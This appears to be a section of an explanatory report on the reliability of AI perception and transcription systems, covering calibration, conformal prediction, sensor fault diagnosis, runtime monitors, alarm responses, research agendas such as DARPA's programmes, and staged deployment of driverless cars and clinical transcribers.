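Calibration is agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Unfamiliar-input detection flags inputs unlike the training data, and fault diagnosis identifies the faulty component. A system can do well at one of these and badly at another. Suppose the clinic's transcriber gets 90% of sentences right when its stated confidence is 90%, but it was built only for English. If a patient answers in Polish, it may write fluent English and still report 90% confidence. It is well calibrated on the clinic's usual recordings but fails to detect an unfamiliar input. Similarly, a monitor may flag the picture from a cracked lens as unfamiliar without identifying whether the cause is the lens or something unusual in the street.

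### Calibration

To measure calibration, testers group reports by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The figures below are invented.

| Average stated confidence | Reports | Correct reports | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 110 (55%) | 5 |
| 80% | 300 | 210 (70%) | 10 |
| 95% | 500 | 425 (85%) | 10 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by each group's share of the reports:

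0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 percentage points

A low calibration error doesn't make the confidence useful. A system that is right 74.5% of the time would have no calibration error if it stated 74.5% for every report, but nobody could use that figure to tell correct reports from wrong ones. The average can also hide opposite errors. Suppose a detector states 90% confidence and is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 70% of the time in fog. If a fifth of its reports come from fog, it is right 90% of the time overall, as stated.

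Image classifiers have often been overconfident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues measured a calibration error of 16.5 percentage points for one network on CIFAR-100. They cut it to 1.3 points by dividing the network's scores by a single fitted number before converting them to probabilities. This correction may not hold when conditions change. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues found that calibration worsened as they corrupted pictures more strongly, even after correction on ordinary pictures. Averaging several separately trained networks helped most. Newer designs have less of this problem, according to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021).

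Speech recognisers can also be overconfident when a word fits the context but not the sound. *Overconfidence Is Key* (Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) reports that two general models, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, had high calibration errors and were frequently overconfident when asked to state their confidence in answers about pictures. Newer models have since replaced both, and there seems to be little comparable evidence for current ones. A buyer should therefore measure calibration on recordings from the intended use, separately for each important condition.

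### Unfamiliar inputs

A common way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to compare the model's internal numbers for a new picture with those for its training pictures, and raise an alarm if they are too far apart. Another is to train a second model to estimate how probable a picture is, but this can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained such models on photographs of animals and vehicles, and the models gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they had learned from.

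Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss the errors a model can make on familiar ones, such as an ordinary street scene. It would also flag some inputs that the model labels correctly, which may include a pedestrian in an unusual costume. Engineers can instead look for the conditions in which perception has failed before. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that learns such conditions as rules people can read. Engineers can question a rule that makes no sense, but the rules can't cover a condition that was absent from the data.

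### A list of labels with a guarantee

Geng and colleagues used conformal prediction to limit a vehicle's perception errors. It can also turn a classifier's single label into a list that contains the correct label with a chosen probability. If α is the share of lists that may omit it, the procedure is:

1. Collect *n* labelled examples that the model did not train on, called the calibration set.
2. Give each example a score for how badly its correct label fits, such as 1 minus the model's probability for that label.
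3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the limit *q*. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For each new picture, output every label whose score is *q* or less.

With 999 examples and α = 5%, *q* is the 950th smallest score. Suppose *q* is 0.85, and the model assigns a new picture a probability of 0.55 for "pedestrian", 0.30 for "cyclist", 0.10 for "sign" and 0.05 for "vehicle". The scores are 0.45, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95, so the list contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist". The planning software can then allow for both.

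The guarantee is:

P(the list contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

The argument requires the new example and the calibration examples to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The score of the new example's correct label is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest. This holds for a model of any quality, but a poor model will produce long lists. With fewer than 19 calibration examples, the rank in step 3 exceeds *n*, and the list must contain every label.

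The 95% is an average over pictures and calibration sets. If the lists contain the correct label for 97% of pictures in clear air and 57% in fog, and 5% of pictures show fog, the average is 95%. A transcriber that lists possible drug names could include the right one for 96% of recordings from most speakers but only 86% for a group making up a tenth of patients, and still average 95%.

Engineers can calculate a separate limit for each condition or group, which gives each one its own guarantee. They need enough examples of each, and the system must recognise which limit to use. Recognising the right limit is hard when fog is just beginning or when nobody has recorded a patient's accent.

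Li and colleagues point out that the guarantee no longer holds if the conditions of use differ from those of the calibration set. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Gibbs and Candès proposed tightening or loosening the limit as errors become known. The clinic could do this using doctors' corrections. A car rarely receives the correct answer in time, and if its detector misses a person entirely, there is no object to label, so the planning software receives no list to warn it.

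### Checks between sensors and modules

A car can also compare the outputs of its components. If the radar reports an object and the camera doesn't report it in the same place, at least one of them is wrong. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) examines when such checks can identify the faulty component.

They adapted a method from the 1960s for finding faulty processors in a computer. In their diagnostic graph, each module of the perception system is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that A checks B. A working module always gives the correct result, "pass" or "fail", but a faulty one may give either. With *n* modules, the results identify every faulty module, provided that there are at most *t* of them, if and only if:

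- *n* is at least 2*t* + 1
- at least *t* other modules check each module
- for every whole number *p* from 0 to *t* − 1, each group of *n* − 2*t* + *p* modules checks more than *p* modules outside the group

Suppose five modules form a ring in which module 1 checks module 2, module 2 checks module 3, and so on until module 5 checks module 1. Each module has only one checker, so *t* is 1. If module 5 reports that module 1 is faulty and all other checks pass, module 1 may be the only faulty one. But module 2 may be faulty as well, because module 1 could have passed it wrongly.

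Antonante and colleagues applied the conditions to an 11-module system that locates a car using GPS, a map, lidar, cameras and motion sensors. One check rejects a GPS position if the map shows water there. The system was guaranteed to identify only one faulty module at a time.

Comparing reports over time adds more checks, since a car cannot suddenly jump to another place. For three fast modules at three successive moments, the number of identifiable faults rose from one to three. However, this method counts each module separately at each moment, so one module that fails at all three moments accounts for all three faults. The paper works through these examples but reports no experiment.

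### Tests of the method in simulation

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes an experiment with Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. The researchers wrote 18 tests that compared the objects reported by the camera, lidar, radar and the software that combines their outputs. A test failed if two components reported different numbers of objects, gave positions at least 2.5 metres apart or assigned different labels.

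The number of faults that the tests were guaranteed to identify depended on how reliable the researchers assumed the tests were. It was five if every test was reliable, three if a test could give a wrong result when everything it compared was faulty, and zero under an even weaker assumption.

Detecting that something was wrong was easier than finding the cause. A simple rule that raised an alarm whenever any test failed was right 89% of the time about whether a fault existed. A probabilistic method identified faults better, with 93% accuracy, but this figure includes the many possible faults it correctly ruled out. In one analysis, about 85% of the faults it reported were real, and it found only about 67% of the real faults.

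In another scenario, a deer crossed the road in front of the simulated car. The radar detected it but the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, and the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view. The camera and lidar both missed it, so their reports agreed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. Comparing sensors can't reveal an error that all the available ones share. A better monitor would also keep a record of recent detections.

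Later work has tried to reduce unnecessary alarms and the need for extra sensors. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that perception failures are too frequent for a car to make a safety manoeuvre after each one. A missed car matters if it is about to cross the planned path, but hardly at all if it is parked well away from it. Their monitor constructs an alternative scene that includes the missed car, predicts how everyone will move in both scenes, and estimates:

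relative risk = P(*B* > θ | *A* ≤ θ)

Here *A* is the danger in the reported scene, *B* is the danger in the alternative scene, and θ is the acceptable limit. The monitor raises an alarm when it is confident that this probability exceeds 90%.

In 100 simulated scenarios with deliberate perception failures, 24 led to a collision. The monitor caught 22 of them and raised five false alarms. An earlier method, which assumed that other road users might steer towards a collision, caught 23 but raised about 71 false alarms. The researchers built the new monitor's alternative scenes by adding small errors to the true scene, an advantage that a real car would lack. The result therefore shows how well the monitor detects danger once another program has correctly diagnosed the failure.

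A system with only one camera can still diagnose why its images are unreliable. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) describes a program tested on a simulated spacecraft near an asteroid. The program predicts how measures such as sharpness and the number of visible landmarks would change if the lens were damaged, the light were poor or the craft were spinning, then compares these predictions with the actual values. It identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but identified mild faults only when it also turned the spacecraft to get a more informative view. The method assumes one fault at a time, so it could misinterpret a damaged lens in poor light.

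Other monitors check a single stream of reports for contradictions. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that checks temporal-logic rules, such as those against vanishing pedestrians, while a simulated car drives. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) cites a "robot monitor" that assesses the vehicle's hardware and software together at Zoox, an American driverless-taxi company. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that no single method detects every failure. For example, a robot that picks up the wrong cup may not trigger a system-health alarm.

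### What to do after an alarm

The right response to unreliable output depends on how much time is left to act. A transcriber can abstain by writing "inaudible", but the perception system in a moving car can't simply stop reporting.

Handing control to a driver takes several seconds. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was about 4.5 seconds, or 6 seconds if they had been reading. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 62 metres in 4.5 seconds, so it can't rely on the driver to avoid a person 35 metres ahead. In the 2023 study of risky perception failures, half the alarms came about 3 seconds or less before the collision. People react faster in emergencies, but they also need time to understand the situation. Under UN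 Regulation 157, the driver normally has at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a system in which an onboard monitor passes problems it can't resolve to a remote operator, who sees the car's camera and lidar data. This helps when a taxi is waiting in front of an unfamiliar obstacle, but less in dense fog, because the operator sees the same poor images.

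Slowing down is often safer because it reduces the distance at which the detector must work. If fog cuts the detector's reliable range to 20 metres, the wet-road car from the hazard analysis can still stop in time at 35 kilometres an hour. The car could also switch to a simpler system that brakes for any large radar reflection ahead, without trying to classify it. This system must not depend on the component that failed. It may brake unnecessarily for a metal sign.

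False alarms also make people less likely to respond to real ones. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If only a quarter of alarms are true, and operators respond to a quarter of them without being able to tell which are real, they will ignore three quarters of the real dangers. People can also trust a system too much, which is called automation bias. Kshirsagar notes that people may go from one extreme to the other after a single failure.

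### The cost of checking a transcript

In the clinic, a false alarm costs a listener's time. Suppose 100,000 sentences contain 100 dangerous errors, the software flags the sentences with the lowest confidence first, and checking one takes 20 seconds. With invented detection rates, the results might be:

| Sentences flagged | Dangerous errors flagged | Dangerous errors not flagged | Listening time |
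|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 5.6 hours |
| 5,000 | 80 | 20 | 28 hours |
| 20,000 | 95 | 5 | 111 hours |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0 | 556 hours |

In the first 1,000 checks, listeners find an error about every 7 minutes. Between 5,000 and 20,000 checks, they find only one every 5.6 hours. After 20,000 checks, five errors remain, which is too many for a clinic that allows one dangerous error per 100,000 sentences. If listeners notice only 80% of the errors they hear, 20 remain even after they check every sentence. The clinic therefore needs a better transcriber as well as a monitor.

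The clinic can use its listeners' time better by considering the harm as well as the chance of an error. It should flag a sentence if:

probability of an error × listening time worth spending to prevent it > time to check the sentence

If preventing an ordinary dangerous error is worth two hours of listening, the clinic should check sentences with an error probability above 1 in 360. For a sentence about a penicillin allergy, it might accept 20 hours of listening to prevent an error, which lowers the threshold to 1 in 3,600. The rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. If the transcriber's estimated risk is 1 in 5,000 when the real risk is 1 in 500, the clinic would leave the allergy sentence unchecked.

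The transcriber can also assign high confidence to sentences it has invented. The clinic should therefore flag any words the transcriber writes where a separate program detects no speech. If that program misses a whisper, checking the flagged words takes 20 seconds of listening, whereas discarding the audio could remove what the patient said.

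## Research programmes proposed before wide deployment

Listeners and monitors can catch some of an AI transcriber's errors, but a clinic still needs a transcriber that makes fewer of them. Several groups want more research done before perception systems are deployed more widely, but they disagree about what is missing. Some want better ways to state and prove requirements. Others want defences against deception, models that work more like the human brain, or better engineering of the rest of the system.

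### Agendas for verification

A verification program needs a model of the system, a model of its surroundings and a property to prove. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) argues that all three are hard to supply for a system that learns. It names five challenges and proposes a response to each.

| Challenge | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| Nobody can list everything that matters in rush-hour traffic | Work out which assumptions about the surroundings safety depends on, and monitor them in use |
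| Object recognition has no formal specification | Specify the behaviour of the whole system instead |
| A learned model is complex and may keep changing | Analyse a simpler model that includes its uncertainty, and have it explain its predictions |
| Verification programs are too slow and mostly answer yes or no | Generate random but realistic tests, and measure how well the system meets each requirement |
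| Engineers often verify a system only after building it | Derive the training data and the design from the specification, and combine checks at design time with checks in use |

The second response is to set a rule for the complete system rather than for the detector, so no definition of a pedestrian is needed. For example, the rule might be that a moving car must keep a minimum distance from every object. *VERIFAI* (2019) introduced a toolkit that varies meaningful features of a scene, such as a car's position, and checks whether the system still obeys such a rule.

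A simulator has the true distance to every object, so it can apply such a rule exactly. The approach is much less useful for the clinic or the bank. In the clinic, a wrong drug name may do harm months later, when another doctor reads it, and no equation connects the error to the harm. For learned components, Seshia and colleagues suggest inferring a "likely specification" from examples of behaviour, but this could reproduce the component's faults. If a detector has never reported a wheelchair user, the inferred specification might exclude wheelchair users from its definition of pedestrians.

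Leahy and colleagues, a working group of the engineering society IEEE, focus more on what a system should do after something goes wrong. A monitor can detect that a car no longer slows as quickly as it should, but this doesn't determine whether the car should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in safer conditions. They want research on how to specify and verify that choice. They also want precise definitions of the conditions in which systems are meant to operate in places less orderly than roads, such as homes, and systems that warn users when changed conditions have weakened the original verification. They rank these goals by how soon usable solutions are likely, but give no dates.

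In a 2026 report that grew out of a 2024 workshop, Farrell and colleagues hope for shared test cases, standard terminology, scoring methods and templates for safety evidence within 10 years. They expect languages for component contracts, and programs that build monitors from specifications, to take 10 to 20 years, and broad acceptance by regulators to take more than 20.

The roadmap singles out vision-based perception because driverless cars and household robots depend on recognising objects, and it predicts that verifying perception will need a mixture of proof, simulation and testing. It also proposes attaching a contract to each perception component that other software can read. For example, a pedestrian detector's contract might state the light levels at which it can detect people 35 metres away, so that the planning software could slow the car in darker streets. However, machine learning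 is central to only three of the workshop's eleven case studies, so most of the experience behind the roadmap comes from other parts of robots.

### DARPA's three programmes

The American defence research agency DARPA has funded work on several of these gaps. Its accounts of three programmes describe software that others can use, but give no failure rate that a buyer could write into a requirement.

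| Programme | Dates | Goal | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | Announced in 2017 | Safety assurance that continues while a learning system is in use | Tools for design, proof, simulation and assurance cases |
| GARD | Announced in 2019, due to end in fiscal 2024 | Defences against broad categories of deception | A testbed, a toolbox of attacks and defences, a dataset on printed patches, training material |
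| SemaFor | 2020 to September 2024 | Detecting manipulated media, tracing their source and judging whether the intent was malicious | A catalogue of open-source tools and a detection competition |

DARPA (2017) presented Assured Autonomy as a way to make systems such as driverless vehicles and drones more predictable. Existing methods assumed that a system stops learning once it is in use. *Assured Autonomy* describes "continual assurance", in which engineers make a provisional safety claim at design time and keep re-evaluating it as the system and its surroundings change.

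DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes one team's test of its tools on a small aircraft taxiing on an airfield. The aircraft steered around an obstacle, and it stopped when noise or an obstruction degraded the camera image. DARPA does not report the number of trials, and the programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, said that important work remained before real-world deployment. Anyone can now get the resulting software from the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. Farrell and colleagues include an underwater vehicle from the programme in their case studies, and they still list uncertainty about its environment as an open problem.

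DARPA (2019) created Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) because existing defences protected models only against particular attacks chosen in advance. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the agency also wanted a theory of why learned models are vulnerable. DARPA (2021) released the testbed, datasets and tools while the programme was still running. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had received some of the tools. But the RobustBench ranking shows that state-of-the-art defences are still far from guaranteeing robustness.

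DARPA has since started SABER, a programme to build a team that attacks military AI systems in realistic conditions. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have mostly tested attacks in simulation or in controlled physical settings, so the risks on a battlefield "remain largely unknown". The team is to test ground and air vehicles that could enter service within one to three years. Nobody yet knows how well the attacks or the defences from GARD would work on such vehicles.

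DARPA's SemaFor programme relied on semantic errors, such as mismatched earrings on a generated face. *SemaFor* argues that a forger has to get every detail right, while a defender needs to find only one or a few errors. False alarms reduce this advantage, since some people wear mismatched earrings on purpose. If a defender runs 20 independent tests and each wrongly flags 1% of genuine pictures, about 18% of genuine pictures will fail at least one test.

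DARPA (2024) opened the tool catalogue and the competition shortly before the programme ended. DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) announced the agreement under which the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the American safety organisation UL Research Institutes, took over the competition. Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge* reports that the company Aptima has a contract to turn the tools into commercial products.

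### Perception modelled on people

China's research plan on visual and auditory information belonged to a tradition of studying human cognition to improve machine perception. *Brain-inspired artificial intelligence research* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2024), a later Chinese review, argues that current models fit statistical patterns instead of achieving cognition. It attributes differences between human and machine behaviour to differences in how brains and models work. If that is right, a model that processed pictures as people do should be reliable in the same conditions as people are, for example when snow covers half a road sign.

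Wang and colleagues propose eight research directions, including models that simulate particular brain structures and a physical separation between perception and interpretation. This separation might also help with faithfulness, because a checker could compare what a system perceived with what it concluded. But they acknowledge that deep learning has had great success in vision and language while becoming less like the nervous system, which is awkward for their argument.

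Some experiments do link similarity to the brain with robustness. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues found that networks whose internal activity better matched that of an early visual area of the primate brain withstood attacks better. When they put a fixed model of that area in front of ordinary classifiers, the combined networks did 18% better than the originals on a mixture of attacks and natural corruptions.

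It is harder to show that networks are more robust because they are more humanlike. *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) compared how people and networks classified pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People nearly always answered "cat", while standard networks tended to answer "elephant". After training on pictures repainted in many artistic styles, a network relied more on shape and coped better with many distortions. But Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two effects in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* and concluded that the varied training pictures had produced the robustness and that the preference for shape was only a by-product.

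Models can also become robust without resembling people, as the best model in the *LAION-C* comparison did on some distortions.

Critics of the human-like approach also point out that human perception has illusions. In *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds* (1970), Warren replaced one speech sound in a recorded sentence with a cough, and 19 of 20 listeners believed that no sound was missing. A transcription system that heard speech this way would write the whole word without marking it as a guess. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe found that 20 of 24 radiologists looking for nodules in lung scans failed to notice a picture of a gorilla in the last scan.

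People are also less able to check a system that shares their mistakes. A driver, for example, cannot catch a detector's failure to spot a pedestrian if she overlooks the same pedestrian. Developers should therefore copy human processing only where tests show that it reduces errors.

### The whole system or a larger model

Kshirsagar argues that trustworthiness belongs to a whole system and cannot come from a single algorithm, so researchers should not treat explanation, robustness and human factors as separate subjects. Kshirsagar proposes that a system pass a case to a person whenever its uncertainty exceeds a limit set for that field, and handle more cases alone only as evidence accumulates. The article also calls for data work in each field, because labelled failures are rare and experts disagree about labels.

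Failures outside the model support this view. At Kenwood High School, police responded to a cancelled gun alert. In another case, a filter in front of Whisper discarded whispered speech, which a better recogniser would not have recovered.

The opposing view is that larger general models will remove most failures, so engineers will need fewer special precautions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) provided some of the early evidence in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Their model CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, matched an older classifier's 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet and reached 60.2% on sketches of the same categories, where the older classifier reached 25.2%. The wide gap between Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and the older Wav2Vec2-large on the Fair-Speech recordings suggests similar gains in speech recognition.

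Size may not be the main reason large models are robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*, traced CLIP's robustness mainly to the diversity of its training pictures. This suggests a hospital with unusual patients or equipment will still need its own data. Some failures also persist in large models, such as describing pictures that are missing, as reported in *Mirage*. Kshirsagar accepts that large pre-trained models ease the shortage of data but warns that they are harder to audit.

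How much a better model helps depends on what causes the harm. Suppose a hospital has ten harmful incidents a year, six caused by wrong reports and four by people mishandling correct ones. A model with a tenth of the errors would cut the total to 4.6, and the hospital could go lower only by changing how staff use the reports. If nine of the ten came from wrong reports, the same model would cut the total to 1.9. A buyer should therefore investigate past incidents before choosing between a new model and better procedures.

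### Waiting or releasing in stages

Leahy and colleagues write that engineers must be able to verify autonomous systems "before they reach our day-to-day lives, not after". Verifying them first matters because pedestrians do not consent to take part in a car's trials, a fault in shared software affects every vehicle that runs it, and a company that has sold a product widely has strong reasons not to withdraw it.

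Waiting also has drawbacks. Under Farrell and colleagues' timetable, broad regulatory acceptance would take more than two decades. In the RAND report *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves estimated that introducing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver would usually save more lives than waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Over several decades, the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

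That argument depends on knowing that the cars are 10% safer. According to the earlier RAND calculation, proving even a 20% advantage would take billions of miles of driving, so the cars would have to be in wide use before anyone could show that they met the condition for release.

Staged release is a way around this problem, and it can start with what engineers call shadow mode. The clinic's doctors would keep writing their notes as before while the transcriber ran alongside, and listeners would compare its output with the recordings. This would let the clinic collect the 300,000 checked sentences that its error limit requires before any patient depended on a transcript.

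A car's detector can also run in shadow mode, without controlling the car, while a person drives. This cannot show what would have happened if the software had been driving, because it might have braked or steered differently. The software eventually has to drive among people, so supervising each stage is important. Uber's tests in Tempe were also a limited stage, but the company barely supervised its operators.

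Staged release also fails if companies withhold the evidence. In October 2023 a car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her, misclassified the collision as a side impact, and pulled over, dragging her about six metres. Farrell and colleagues cite the case as a reminder that accidents still happen in fairly controlled trials. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later paid a $1.5 million fine. Regulators should therefore decide in advance the conditions for expanding or stopping a trial, and have direct access to the vehicles' data.

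Many perception systems are already in wide use, so it is too late to finish the research before deploying them. Waymo's taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and millions of Teslas can use FSD. In October 2024, Burke and Schellmann of the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians had begun using a transcription tool based on Whisper (*Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things no one ever said*). The tool's maker, Nabla, erased the original audio, citing data safety. Hospitals can still agree to keep using such a tool only if a sample of recordings is kept, with patients' consent, because without the audio nobody can count the sentences it invented.
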